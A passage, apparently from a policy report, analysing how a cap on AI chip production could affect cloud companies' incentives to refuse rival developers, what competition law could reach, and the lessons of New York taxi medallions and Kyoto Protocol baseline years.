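| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud companies invested in AI developers came back as payment for computing, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Developers could use the chips without raising the cash elsewhere, while the cloud companies received an ownership interest or a right to profits, as well as a share of revenue and a customer committed for years. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years.

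The partners also got some discounts that were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, though FTC staff could not tell how they compared with discounts other big customers had negotiated privately. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, and at the time of the FTC report Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Several of the agreements limited the developer's freedom to work with other cloud providers.

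Internal documents suggest that customers without such a deal could not get enough chip time. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of chip time but couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another passage, a few large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and this encouraged hoarding. FTC staff did not know whether startups still faced this difficulty by 2025.

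The staff also worried that a cloud company that owns part of an AI developer might limit the chips it rents to the developer's competitors, because it profits when that developer does well. The report gives no example of this. Its evidence came only from the five companies, and the staff said they were not judging whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*). Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later.

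In one document in the FTC study that is especially relevant to a cap, a cloud company considered what would happen if its partner could not pay for the data centers built to serve it. The company concluded that the risk was small because it could rent the chips to others or use them itself. The same reasoning applies to a tenant that the cloud company would prefer not to have, because the company loses less money by turning a tenant away when that tenant is easier to replace.

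### Who went short in 2026

By autumn 2026, the shortage was affecting well-funded developers as well as poorly funded ones. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that startups were signing with unreliable suppliers, some of which had poor security, because the established ones demanded multi-year contracts and larger down payments. Arcee, a startup that makes open models, had secured funding and computing capacity from one infrastructure company, but the deal collapsed when that company's data center was delayed. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, which investors had valued at $6.8 billion the year before, complained that suppliers had announced large amounts of capacity and then cancelled it or built much less.

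Kawale and Srivastav's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) found that many early startups in India could afford computing because cloud companies had given them free credits, but still waited three or four months for chips. The payments company Juspay, which wanted chips mainly to run existing models for its own programmers, was promised delivery in three to six months. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some companies whose business was leasing and reselling computing capacity were now buying chips because they could no longer lease enough. A production cap would make it much harder for them to buy chips instead.

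Large developers ran short too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in the spring that the company was dropping projects for lack of computing power. At Google, the researcher Noam Shazeer told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favor of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterward. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back. His case shows how fiercely a cloud company's own researchers compete for its chips. There is little public evidence on how Google or any other big cloud company divides chips between its researchers and its tenants, though that division would matter a great deal under a cap.

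By December some developers instead had more capacity than they could use. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, relays a report by The Information that developers with long leases were reselling the excess and that multi-year rents were falling. The evidence comes from brokers and the best-known seller is unnamed, so it's hard to know how much capacity is involved. Still, resale lets newcomers get capacity without depending on a cloud company's goodwill, at least where the original lease allows it.

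These startups describe high prices, long queues, demanding contracts and broken promises, but none claims that a supplier turned it away because it was a competitor. Any of these problems can keep a newcomer out, even when suppliers have no interest in harming anyone.

A high price means that somebody else values the chips more, or at least has more money to spend on them. The newcomer can still get chips if it raises enough money. Competition authorities worry about a different case, in which the supplier refuses an offer as good as the ones it accepts from other customers. Economists call this *foreclosure* when the supplier's aim is to gain in a market where it competes with the customer. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a refusal from a high price, because a supplier with a motive to refuse could quote an absurd price, demand five years' rent in advance, or say that it was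 full. In 2026, a supplier that said it was full would usually have been telling the truth.

### When refusing a rival costs nothing

A cap would change a cloud company's reasons for renting to its rivals. In an invented example, a cloud company that also sells its own AI models earns $100 million a year in profit from renting chips to a rival developer. If the rival vanished, some of its customers would switch to the cloud company's models, which would bring in $60 million.

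Without a cap, the cloud company can get enough chips for every customer who will pay, so turning the rival away does not free chips that it needs for someone else. If it refused, it would lose the $100 million and gain only $60 million. It therefore rents to the rival, even if it is sure that refusing would put the rival out of business.

Under a binding cap, the company has a fixed number of chips and customers waiting to rent them. If it refuses the rival, another tenant rents the same chips at the same price. The company still earns $100 million in rent and also gains the $60 million, so refusing is more profitable. The table shows how the choice depends on what the next tenant would pay.

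| Situation | Profit if it rents to the rival ($ million) | Profit if it refuses ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no replacement tenant | 100 | 60 | Rent |
| Cap, next tenant brings in 100 | 100 | 160 | Refuse |
| Cap, next tenant brings in 50 | 100 | 110 | Refuse |
| Cap, next tenant brings in 30 | 100 | 90 | Rent |

The company refuses the rival whenever the next tenant would bring in more than $40 million, but the rival could still win the chips by offering more. If the next tenant would bring in $100 million, the rival would have to offer more than $160 million, a markup of 60% that no other customer faces. The same cause can therefore lead to a refusal or, for a rival rich enough to pay the markup, a high price.

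The cloud company's motive would be just as strong if the $60 million came from a partner's profits instead of its own models. For example, it might have a right to 30% of the profits of a partner that would earn another $200 million without the rival. This is why FTC staff took an interest in the equity stakes.

The example makes refusal look easier than it would be, partly because the rival might find chips elsewhere. If the rival had a 90% chance of finding them, the expected gain from refusing it would drop from $60 million to $6 million. Refusal would still be profitable if the next tenant offered the same rent, but the rival could get the chips by offering a little over 6% more.

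If a cloud company replaces a rival AI developer with another that is competing for the same customers, it may gain nothing. A bank or a drug company would be a better replacement. The cloud company could also keep the chips for its own AI work, which would both deprive the rival of computing power and improve the cloud company's own models.

A developer that one cloud company refuses can also swap places with another company's customer. If Amazon stopped renting chips to a rival, the rival could outbid a bank for chips at a neocloud, and the bank could rent the chips at Amazon instead. The number of chips for rent would stay the same. The rival would lose some time and pay somewhat more, but it would survive. Refusal would do lasting harm only if companies with a motive to refuse controlled most of the clusters large enough for the rival's work, or if they stopped renting out the chips the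 rival had used.

### Raising a rival's costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, argues that a company can profit from raising its competitors' costs without driving them out of business. The paper compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt and then raises its prices. Economists doubted that predatory pricing was common, because the predator has to lose money now for an uncertain reward later, and the largest seller loses the most. A company that raises its rivals' costs can benefit right away, because the rivals immediately charge more or sell less, which lets it charge more too. The tactic can be profitable even if it also raises the company's own costs, provided that the market price rises by more than those costs do.

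Suppose a cloud company and a rival both sell an AI service at $10 a unit. The cloud company leases extra chips and leaves them idle, which pushes up rents. This adds 20 cents to its own cost per unit and $1 to the rival's. If the price of the service rises to $10.60, the cloud company earns 40 cents more on every unit, while the rival earns 40 cents less. If the cloud company still sells 100 million units at the higher price, it earns $40 million more.

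If a cloud company left chips idle to drive up rents, it could keep rents high for as long as the cap lasted. Without a cap, new chips would soon bring rents down again, and the company would be left paying for its idle chips.

Microsoft has already raised rival cloud companies' costs through software licensing. Amazon and Google rent out computers that run Microsoft software such as Windows Server, and have to pay Microsoft for it. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), they could pay more for some products than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. The Authority concluded that these practices weakened Amazon and Google as competitors in the cloud, though both remained very large. Microsoft did not need a shortage to do this, since it can copy its software at almost no cost. It had a motive and the power to set the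 price, and a cap on chip production would give chip owners more of that power.

A cap would make chip owners richer, but it would not necessarily, by itself, give them an unfair cost advantage over developers that rent. An owner that uses a chip for its own AI service gives up the rent that a tenant would have paid. If the market rent is $2.50 an hour, using the chip costs the owner $2.50 an hour, whatever it originally paid for the chip. A sensible owner would account for this when setting its prices, so a newcomer paying market rent could still compete.

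The objection is sound but incomplete. An owner with a large windfall could afford to sell its AI services below their true cost for years, or outbid newcomers for researchers. It would also have chips whenever it wanted them, while a newcomer might have to wait months for a cluster even if it paid the market price.

### Suppliers with a reason to say yes

Many cloud companies have no AI models of their own to protect. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave make their money by renting out chips, so they have no reason to turn down a good offer from a new developer. Under a cap, they would be the main check on foreclosure. But much of their capacity is committed to long contracts with large AI developers, so they might be willing to rent to a newcomer and still have no free chips for years.

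Companies that build AI models often rent computing power to their competitors. Anthropic has rented from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, all of which develop their own models. Hindustan Times describes Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as bitter rivals, yet SpaceX rented to Anthropic during a shortage, when it could presumably have found other tenants. SpaceX may have wanted the rent more than it feared the competition, or doubted that refusing would do Anthropic much harm. The Amazon and Google deals are weaker evidence that companies will rent to competitors, because both own shares in Anthropic and gain from its success.

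Well-funded newcomers have also been able to get compute despite a shortage. Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023, and by the following year it was running about 100,000 H100s in its own data center in Memphis. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller AI developers have been reserving capacity for more than four years at a time and paying over 20% in advance. A cap would remove some of these options. xAI bought huge numbers of newly made chips, but a newcomer under a tight cap would have to persuade someone to give up chips already in use, and each such purchase would raise the price of the next.

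Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, reportedly got around a more severe restriction, the US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand containing Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell product. He attributed this to a White House statement, and the US government has its own reasons for making the claim. If the claim is right, a company that could not legally buy the best chips was able to rent them.

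In late 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close that route with an interim rule that requires licences to export advanced chips and servers to any data center in the world that might provide computing power to Chinese companies. Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers had once decided it had no authority over such remote use. The rule does not concern competition between cloud companies, but it affects latecomers in a similar way. A country without many chips can rent them abroad only as long as the governments that control the supply allow it.

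### What competition law can reach

Competition law is stronger against agreements and acquisitions than against a supplier that acts alone. American authorities can challenge a contract that stops a developer from using other clouds if the contract is likely to reduce competition substantially. They can challenge a cloud company's purchase of shares in a developer on the same grounds, even if the company buys only part of the developer.

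Charging a high price is usually legal in the United States, even for a monopolist. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, encourages companies to invest and take risks. The rule still applies to a company whose old chips gain value from a cap, though the Court's reasoning fits that case badly because the company took no extra risk to earn the gain.

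American courts also usually let companies choose their customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company with three ski mountains stopped selling a joint lift ticket with a smaller competitor and refused to sell the competitor tickets to its mountains even at full retail price. The Supreme Court took this as a sign that the company was giving up immediate profit to hurt its rival. Later courts have treated such a sacrifice as important evidence.

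Under a cap, a cloud company could refuse to rent to a rival without losing money, because another tenant would pay the same price. In the invented example, the company would lose $100 million by refusing the rival if there were no cap, and a court could ask why it accepted the loss. Under a cap, its lawyers could show that every chip was in use and every tenant was paying the market rate. Courts would therefore lose their best evidence of foreclosure when cloud companies would be most tempted to shut rivals out.

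European law is somewhat more open to such claims. Under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company generally had to share a facility only if competitors could not do without it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that this test does not apply to a platform that its owner built for other companies to use. A public cloud seems to fit that description. The cloud company could still justify a refusal, and a lack of spare chips would be an obvious reason. The claimant would also have to show that the cloud company was dominant, and if five of them each refused a newcomer independently, perhaps none would count as dominant.

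The UK has a more flexible power, which it has so far chosen not to use on cloud services. Its competition regulator, the CMA, can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for its conduct without first proving that it broke the law. CMA investigators found in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, and both had earned well above their cost of capital for years. Google had 5% to 10% of the market. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status.

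The investigation was mainly about ordinary cloud services, and its findings on AI are narrower. The CMA concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud, partly because ordinary computing is no substitute for AI chips and few customers, mostly AI developers, rented those chips. It also found that contracts with a spending commitment did no harm in their current form, because other suppliers could profitably compete for the customers. That finding would be less reliable under a cap, because a supplier with no spare chips can't win a customer away from Amazon, however good its terms.

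On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board declined to follow the recommendation. It accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to lower their fees for moving data out and make their clouds work better with others, according to Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) reports that the board pointed to changes the companies had already made and planned to review progress after six months.

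By October, both companies had dropped data transfer fees for departing customers and had started to link their data centers with competitors', beginning with Google's, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA said barriers remained and kept open the option of a formal cloud investigation. These measures help customers who can switch to another cloud, but they do little for a developer that can't find available chips at any other provider.

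The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, and on 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status there. Its final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the CMA would treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity", so it could act on the licence terms that make Microsoft software more expensive on other clouds. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view of its position in software. A designation would not let the CMA decide who gets Microsoft's AI chips, so a government that wanted to guarantee newcomers a share under a cap would probably have to write that guarantee into the cap.

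## New York taxi medallions and why caps are hard to lift

New York City has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937. Each taxi needs a licence called a *medallion*, which cost $10 in 1937 and about $1 million in 2014. By then many owners had bought at high prices with borrowed money, so repealing the limit would have ruined people who had never received the windfall. A cap on AI chips could become hard to lift for the same reason, though chips, unlike medallions, wear out.

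### From $10 to $1 million

Suska's *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing* traces limits on taxi numbers to the Great Depression, when too many taxis were competing for too few passengers. Some drivers saved money by skipping repairs or insurance. Boston limited its taxis in 1930, Chicago in 1934 and New York in 1937, when it issued 13,566 medallions. Owners had to follow rules on fares and safety, and in return only they could pick up people who hailed a cab on the street. The number of medallions in New York fell to 11,787 in the 1940s and stayed there until 1996, according to a study of other cities' limits by the D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer.

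Because medallions were scarce and owners could sell or lease them, they soon had a market price. The original $10 was worth about $168 in 2016 dollars, according to Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*. The price reached $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014, according to Schisgall (2024), in *‘I Don’t See No Future’*. Owners gained about 14% a year over those twelve years, in addition to what the taxi earned.

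The city had a stake in high prices too. Since 1980 it has taxed medallion sales at 5%, and from 1996 it auctioned new medallions. Wyman cites a lawsuit in which medallion lenders said the city had raised about $85 million from 400 medallions in 1996 and 1997, and nearly $338 million from the same number in fiscal 2014. The city expected another $1.6 billion by 2019.

### Loans and the collapse

Most drivers could not pay such prices from savings. *Distressed Drivers*, a law review article on the debt crisis, describes a driver named Alix who borrowed the entire $385,000 price of his medallion. His friends had told him he could sell it in fifteen or twenty years and retire on the proceeds. Other drivers borrowed against medallions they already owned, to buy a house or pay for their children's education. Many of these loans lasted only three to five years and ended in a balloon payment, a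 single large sum that repaid most of the debt. Drivers expected to cover it with a new loan, which was easy to get as long as medallion prices kept rising.

Easy credit also pushed prices up. Brian Rosenthal, who investigated the industry for the New York Times, found that lenders made risky loans on terms drivers often did not understand, and that some industry leaders overpaid for medallions to inflate the price. The $1 million price therefore reflected a speculative bubble as well as the city's limit on medallions, and it would probably have fallen somewhat even without new competition.

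In February 2014 the city auctioned 168 medallions and received 297 bids. The winners paid between about $805,000 and $965,000. One winner, a taxi driver from Bangladesh, bought a medallion with a partner for $910,013 and told the New York Post that it would pay for his retirement.

By the end of that year prices were falling fast. Uber had expanded its New York fleet from 7,000 cars to 16,000, none of which needed a medallion. According to the New York City Council, the average medallion sold for $164,518 in November 2019, about 84% below $1 million. A taxi's daily fares had fallen by 52% in six years. Medallions lost a larger share of their value than taxis lost in fares, partly because the bubble had burst and partly because the costs of the car, the fuel and the driver's living did not fall with fares. After those costs, much less was left to pay for the medallion.

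Lorenzo Ponce, one of the drivers Schisgall interviewed, bought a medallion for $550,000 in 2009 with $100,000 down. Fifteen years later he still owed more than $400,000. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that at least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018.

After protests and a hunger strike, the city agreed on a debt relief plan in 2022 with the drivers' union and Marblegate, the largest medallion lender. Participating lenders cut each loan to $200,000. The city paid $30,000, leaving the driver to repay $170,000 over 25 years. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Medallion Relief Program* (2022) capped the interest rate at 7.3%, which limited payments to about $1,234 a month. The city also guaranteed the loans, so a driver who defaulted would no longer lose a home or savings.

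By February 2025, this plan and a smaller one from 2021 had removed $471 million of debt for 2,034 owners, according to the city taxi commissioner's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program* (2025). The city had paid $65.7 million in grants and set aside $50 million for the guarantees, so lenders bore most of the loss. Even on the new terms, the owners of 419 medallions were at least 90 days behind on payments.

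The $471 million in relief was about 4% of the fall in the medallions' total value. The city's 13,587 medallions were worth $13.6 billion at $1 million each, and $2.2 billion at the November 2019 average. But many of the owners who lost most on paper had bought decades earlier for very little and didn't need debt relief.

### The transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programs that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He argued that those already in the industry when a program began had taken the gains.

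Suppose a city limits its taxis and gives the existing drivers licences for free. The limit raises each taxi's profit by $20,000 a year, and investors want a 10% return. A buyer who expects the limit to last forever will pay $200,000 for a licence, because $20,000 is 10% of that. A driver who received a licence for free can sell it and retire with the whole $200,000. The buyer collects the extra $20,000 every year but is no richer than if he had invested the money elsewhere, while passengers keep paying higher fares.

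Now suppose the buyer put in $40,000 of savings and borrowed the other $160,000. If the city repeals the limit, the licence becomes worthless. The buyer loses the savings and still owes $160,000, while the retired driver keeps the $200,000. A repeal would be unfair to the buyer, and the city has no practical way to recover the money from the retired driver. Carden and Moore (2025) point out in *The transitional gains trap* that such losses are why people fight to keep a privilege that earns them only a normal return.

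The buyer has reason to oppose even a modest increase in the number of taxis. If new licences cut the extra profit from $20,000 to $15,000, the price of a licence falls to $150,000. That is less than the buyer owes on the loan, so the buyer has lost the savings put into the purchase. An increase that buyers already expected would not cause this loss, because they would have paid less for the licence.

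Drivers who leased their licences gained nothing from the limit either. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *The effects of quantity restrictions in the taxi market* cites an OECD report that found no evidence that drivers earned more in cities with limits. In Melbourne, where a licence was worth almost A$500,000, drivers made an estimated A$8 to A$14 an hour. In New York, operating costs from late 2022 to May 2026 rose 24% for drivers who leased their taxis and fell about 6% for those who owned the car and the medallion, according to World Journal's *黃色計程車 營運成本4年漲16% 司機年收估沒6萬*.

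The British economist John Kay thought New York could never lift its cap on taxi medallions. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, written in 2004 when a medallion cost about $250,000, he argued that deregulation would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers. He doubted that a gradual phase-out would work either, since few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value.

Ten years later Uber did most of the damage that Kay had expected from repeal, without the city having to vote on ending the limit. The city had licensed Uber in 2011 under the lighter rules for cars booked in advance. The trap protected the medallion system from political opponents but not from a close substitute. A chip cap would have the same weakness if companies could train AI models on processors it did not count.

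### Why governments rarely buy the holders out

A post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour challenges Tullock with an argument from Donald Wittman, an economist who thinks democracies waste less than their critics believe. If passengers would gain more from repeal than licence holders would lose, passengers could compensate the holders in full and still be better off. Nobody would have a reason to object, so it is puzzling that cities do not repeal the caps and compensate the holders.

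In the invented city, buying all 10,000 licences at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion. If the city could borrow the money at 5%, it would pay $100 million a year in interest. The limit had been adding $200 million a year to fares, so the city could cover the interest with a charge on rides and fares would still fall. At 10%, though, the interest would equal the full $200 million, and passengers would gain nothing until the city had paid off some of the debt.

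The post proposes a similar deal for Canadian dairy farmers, whose production quotas keep milk prices high. The government would abolish the quotas and compensate the farmers with money from a tax on milk. The post attributes the lack of progress to voters, who would notice the new tax, though many do not realise that the quotas already make them pay more for milk. Farmers could also exploit this confusion to demand a larger payment.

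A government also can't promise to stay out of the market afterward, so the farmers could take the money and then campaign to get their protection back. One reader of the blog thought farmers had enough public sympathy to succeed, but that taxi drivers probably did not.

New York's debt relief shows how hard it can be to get everyone to accept a deal. The city offered $30,000 in cash and a guarantee for each loan, but several lenders refused to take part, and the city had no power to force them. The drivers' union estimated that their refusal left out between 250 and 400 drivers. One lender, S & R Medallion, did not want to wait 25 years for its money. Others had bought their loans at a discount and could hope for a quicker profit by demanding the balloon payments.

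Some scholars think governments should not compensate licence holders. Wyman argues that people invest too much in risky assets if they expect the public to cover their losses. Passengers would also pay twice for a bad policy, first in high fares while the limit lasted and then in compensation when it ended. She adds that owners had been warned, since a professor predicted in the New York Times Magazine in 1998 that people would one day summon taxis without medallions by pressing a few buttons on their phones. She thinks fairness might justify an exception for drivers who owned a single medallion. Suska agrees with Wyman that owners have no good constitutional claim to compensation, but thinks legislatures might still be wise to pay it because it would make reform easier.

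Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, gives a more cynical answer to Wittman's puzzle. Tullock treated the creation of these gains as a mistake, but Holcombe suggests that politicians can use them to extract money or support from the holders. An owner whose licence is worth $200,000 only because of a city rule will pay a good deal to keep that rule. Buying out the holders would end this source of money and support, so politicians have little reason to propose a buyout.

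New York's experience gives this theory some support, because the city earned hundreds of millions of dollars from auctioning medallions and taxing every sale. But that money went into the public budget, and the city later licensed Uber, which ruined the medallion market. Officials may not have foreseen Uber's effect, but they were not guarding this income very carefully.

### Dublin and the Australian states

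Dublin shows that a government can lift a limit on taxi licences without first buying out the holders. By the late 1990s the city was badly short of taxis. Kay describes a compromise in which the government would give new licences to existing holders, who could sell them to newcomers. This would partly make up for the fall in value of their old licences. In October 2000 the Irish High Court ruled against the plan, and the government abolished the limit a few weeks later.

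A 1998 forecast estimated that the city would need 5,901 taxis by 2008, but the number had grown to about 12,500 by then. Licence holders sued for their losses. In *Gorman* (2001), the High Court accepted that a licence was property but held that its owner had always run the risk that the law would change. Wyman reports that the government still paid limited compensation to some holders under political pressure, and that it restored limits on the number of licences after the 2008 economic crisis.

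Dublin's taxi licence holders suffered the losses Tullock predicted, but they could not prevent repeal once a court had ruled out the compromise. Holcombe's theory is harder to test here because the court forced the government to act. The return of the limits is the best evidence for the worry that a government cannot commit to keeping entry open. If Dublin had paid holders the full value of their licences in 2000, it would have bought about a decade of open entry.

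Several Australian states did pay their licence holders. Victoria abolished its limit on taxi licences in 2017 and paid owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 each for up to three more. It raised money for this with a A$1 charge on each trip, much like the milk tax in the Canadian proposal. New South Wales also used a charge on trips to compensate its holders.

A Melbourne owner with one licence received only about a fifth of what it had once been worth. Wittman was right that a government can compensate the losers, but the Australian states did so only after ride-hailing had destroyed much of the licences' value. By then a buyout was much cheaper and the holders had less bargaining power. When Massachusetts lawmakers legalised Uber in 2016, they considered buying back medallions but decided it would cost too much. Instead, they offered taxi companies a share of a small charge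 on Uber and Lyft rides.

### Why the trap would be weaker for chips

Two differences between AI chips and medallions reduce what a chip owner could lose from the repeal of a cap. A chip wears out, while a medallion can last forever. A chip would also still do useful work after the cap ended, while a medallion has no use apart from the limit on taxis.

The chip in the earlier valuation example has a service life of eight years and earns $12,520 a year after running costs while the cap lasts. The table compares it with a hypothetical licence that earns the same amount every year forever. It assumes the worst case for the chip's owner, which is that old chips earn nothing once the cap ends. The amounts in the table are present values at a 10% discount rate.

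| Asset | Loss if the cap ends today ($) | Loss if the cap ends in four years ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with seven years left | 61,000 | 21,300 |
| Chip with four years left | 39,700 | 0 |
| Chip with one year left | 11,400 | 0 |
| Licence that never expires | 125,200 | 85,500 |

The chip owner's possible loss shrinks every year, while the licence holder's stays at $125,200. If the cap stopped all production of AI chips, owners could not replace chips that wore out, and after eight years they would have none left to protect. The actual losses would also be smaller than those in the table. If rents fell to the level they would have reached without a cap, the owner of a chip with seven years left would lose about $47,400 instead of $61,000. Rents would probably take time to fall that far, because factories would need time to increase production.

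Advance notice would also work better for chips than Kay expected it to work for taxis. If a government announced that the cap would end in four years, nobody whose chip had four years or less to run would lose anything. With eight years' notice, no current chip owner would lose, but the licence holder would still be $58,400 worse off. People already buy chips knowing that they will lose all their value within a few years, so a fixed end date would lower the price of any chip due to outlast the cap but would not destroy the market.

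### Rights to replace worn-out chips

If the cap allowed enough production to replace old chips, the trap would persist. Suppose a company replaces an eighth of its chips each year, so that it always has chips of every age. An immediate end to the cap just after a year's delivery would cost the company an average of $41,700 a chip, whether in year one or year thirty.

The government's method of distributing new chips would determine who had received the windfall by then. If manufacturers could charge whatever buyers would pay, a new chip would sell for up to $66,800, its full value under the cap. Manufacturers would then collect the scarcity rent, and their production quotas would be like taxi medallions. A chipmaker that bought a rival for its quota would be in the same position as a driver who bought a medallion at the market price.

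If each holder had the right to replace its own chips at an ordinary price, the scarcity rent would stay with the holders. For example, a holder might be able to buy a new chip for $30,000 every eight years, saving $36,800 each time. The right would outlast each chip, so if the cap were expected to last forever, the right would be worth about $32,200 just after a replacement and $69,000 just before the next. A company that bought the right for $69,000 would have received no windfall, and would lose the full amount if the government lifted the cap.

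Governments might create such a right without intending to, for example through a seemingly routine maintenance rule that let data centers replace broken chips one for one. If a company could sell a data center together with its permission to replace the chips, the buyer would pay for that permission too.

### Loans secured on chips

AI companies already borrow heavily against their chips. CoreWeave arranged a $2.3 billion loan facility secured on Nvidia chips in August 2023 and another of $7.5 billion in May 2024. Together, the two facilities total $9.8 billion, more than twenty times the debt that New York's relief plans removed. IREN and Nscale have also taken out loans to buy chips.

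A loan would not increase the total loss from lifting a cap, but it would shift part of the loss to the lender and could bankrupt the owner. Suppose a company buys a new chip for $66,800 during the cap and borrows 80% of the price, or $53,400, at 10% interest, repaying it in equal yearly amounts over eight years. With four years left, it still owes $31,700 on a chip worth $39,700. If the cap then ends and the chip earns nothing, the company loses its $8,000 stake and has to repay the $31,700 from other income, and the lender loses whatever the company can't repay.

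The danger shrinks over time because the company pays off this loan as the chip ages. It would not shrink if the company paid only interest and left the full amount until the end, as many New York drivers nearly did with their balloon loans. With four years left, the company would still owe $53,400, more than the chip would be worth even if the cap continued. Lenders accepted such loans on medallions because they expected the price to keep rising. They would be less likely to accept them on a chip that steadily wears out, but a permanent right to replace the chip could serve as security, as medallions did.

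Loans made before anyone expected a cap would pose less of a problem. Lenders would have based them on ordinary chip prices, and often on a tenant's long contract too, so the cap would make repayment safer while it lasted. Loans made later, based on scarcity prices, would be more dangerous because both the borrowers and their lenders would want the cap to stay.

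## The Kyoto Protocol and the choice of a baseline year

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions and let them trade emission rights. It set each limit relative to a *baseline year*, the year whose output or holdings determine each party's share under a cap. For most countries this was 1990, just before the Soviet Union broke up, so Russia and Ukraine received rights for factories that had since closed. Governments that divided AI chip production according to past holdings would also have to choose a year, and the choice would shift much of the windfall from one country to another.

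### How Russia and Ukraine got more than they needed

The first limits covered the five years from 2008 to 2012. Each country received tradable units, and each unit allowed it to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases:

units = baseline emissions × target × 5 years

The European Union's target was 92% of its baseline. Russia and Ukraine had a target of 100%, so they only had to stay at or below their 1990 level. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) points out that both countries' emissions had already dropped well below that level when negotiators set the targets.

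Ukraine's 1990 emissions were about 930 million tonnes, which entitled it to roughly 4.6 billion units. It emitted about 2 billion tonnes over the five years, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*, which left it about 2.6 billion units to spare. Critics called such surpluses "hot air" because a country could sell them without doing anything to cut its emissions.

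The surplus across all countries came to more than 13 billion units. Russia had 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion, Poland 0.8 billion and Romania 0.7 billion. Britain and Germany had about 0.5 billion each, partly because of the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Some formerly communist countries had negotiated even earlier baselines, from before their economies collapsed. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987.

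Negotiators could see in 1997 that Russia would have surplus emission rights, but not how many. In *The Kyoto Protocol Carbon Bubble*, Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor forecast a Russian surplus of between 9 million and 900 million tonnes of carbon (33 million to 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide). The actual surplus was well above the top of that range, although the forecast covered only carbon dioxide from energy and the treaty also covered other gases.

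### Who bought the surplus

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part emitted more than their limits. The nine, which included Japan, Spain and Austria, could make up the difference by buying units from other countries or credits from projects that cut emissions. In the first sales that governments announced, in autumn 2008, Hungary sold 8 million units to Belgium and Spain, according to 3CSEP's *Green Investment Schemes*. Japan later became a major buyer.

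The research firm Point Carbon valued all such sales up to about the end of 2010 at €1.9 billion. Even at €5 a unit, that would have paid for only 380 million units, or about 3% of the eventual surplus. The United States, which would probably have been the largest buyer, had refused to ratify the treaty. *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol* had predicted that the American withdrawal would substantially lower the price of units, though Russia and Ukraine, as the dominant sellers, might raise it again.

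Several governments were also reluctant to buy hot air. To reassure these governments, sellers committed to spend the proceeds on environmental projects through green investment schemes. Hungary passed the first national law for such a scheme in 2007. The Czech Republic used its scheme to insulate homes, install renewable energy in them and replace coal with biomass. But Qiao (2008) notes in *Green Investment Scheme (GIS)* that no international rules governed these schemes, so a buyer had to rely on its contract and the seller's own laws.

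Even an honestly run scheme might not cancel out the extra emissions. Suppose a country sells a unit for €10 and spends the money on insulation that costs €40 for each tonne it saves. The buyer can emit another tonne, but the insulation saves only a quarter of a tonne. The seller is already far below its limit, so that saving also gives it another quarter of a unit to sell.

### The limits agreed at Doha

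The original rules let countries carry all their unused units into the next period. In December 2012, at a conference in Doha, governments agreed on emission limits for 2013 to 2020. Countries could still carry over their old units, but had to keep them in a separate reserve and could use them only if their emissions exceeded their new allocation. Each country could buy old units equal to at most 2% of its own first-period allocation. Countries without a new target could not sell old units to countries that had one, which shut out Russia because it had declined a new target.

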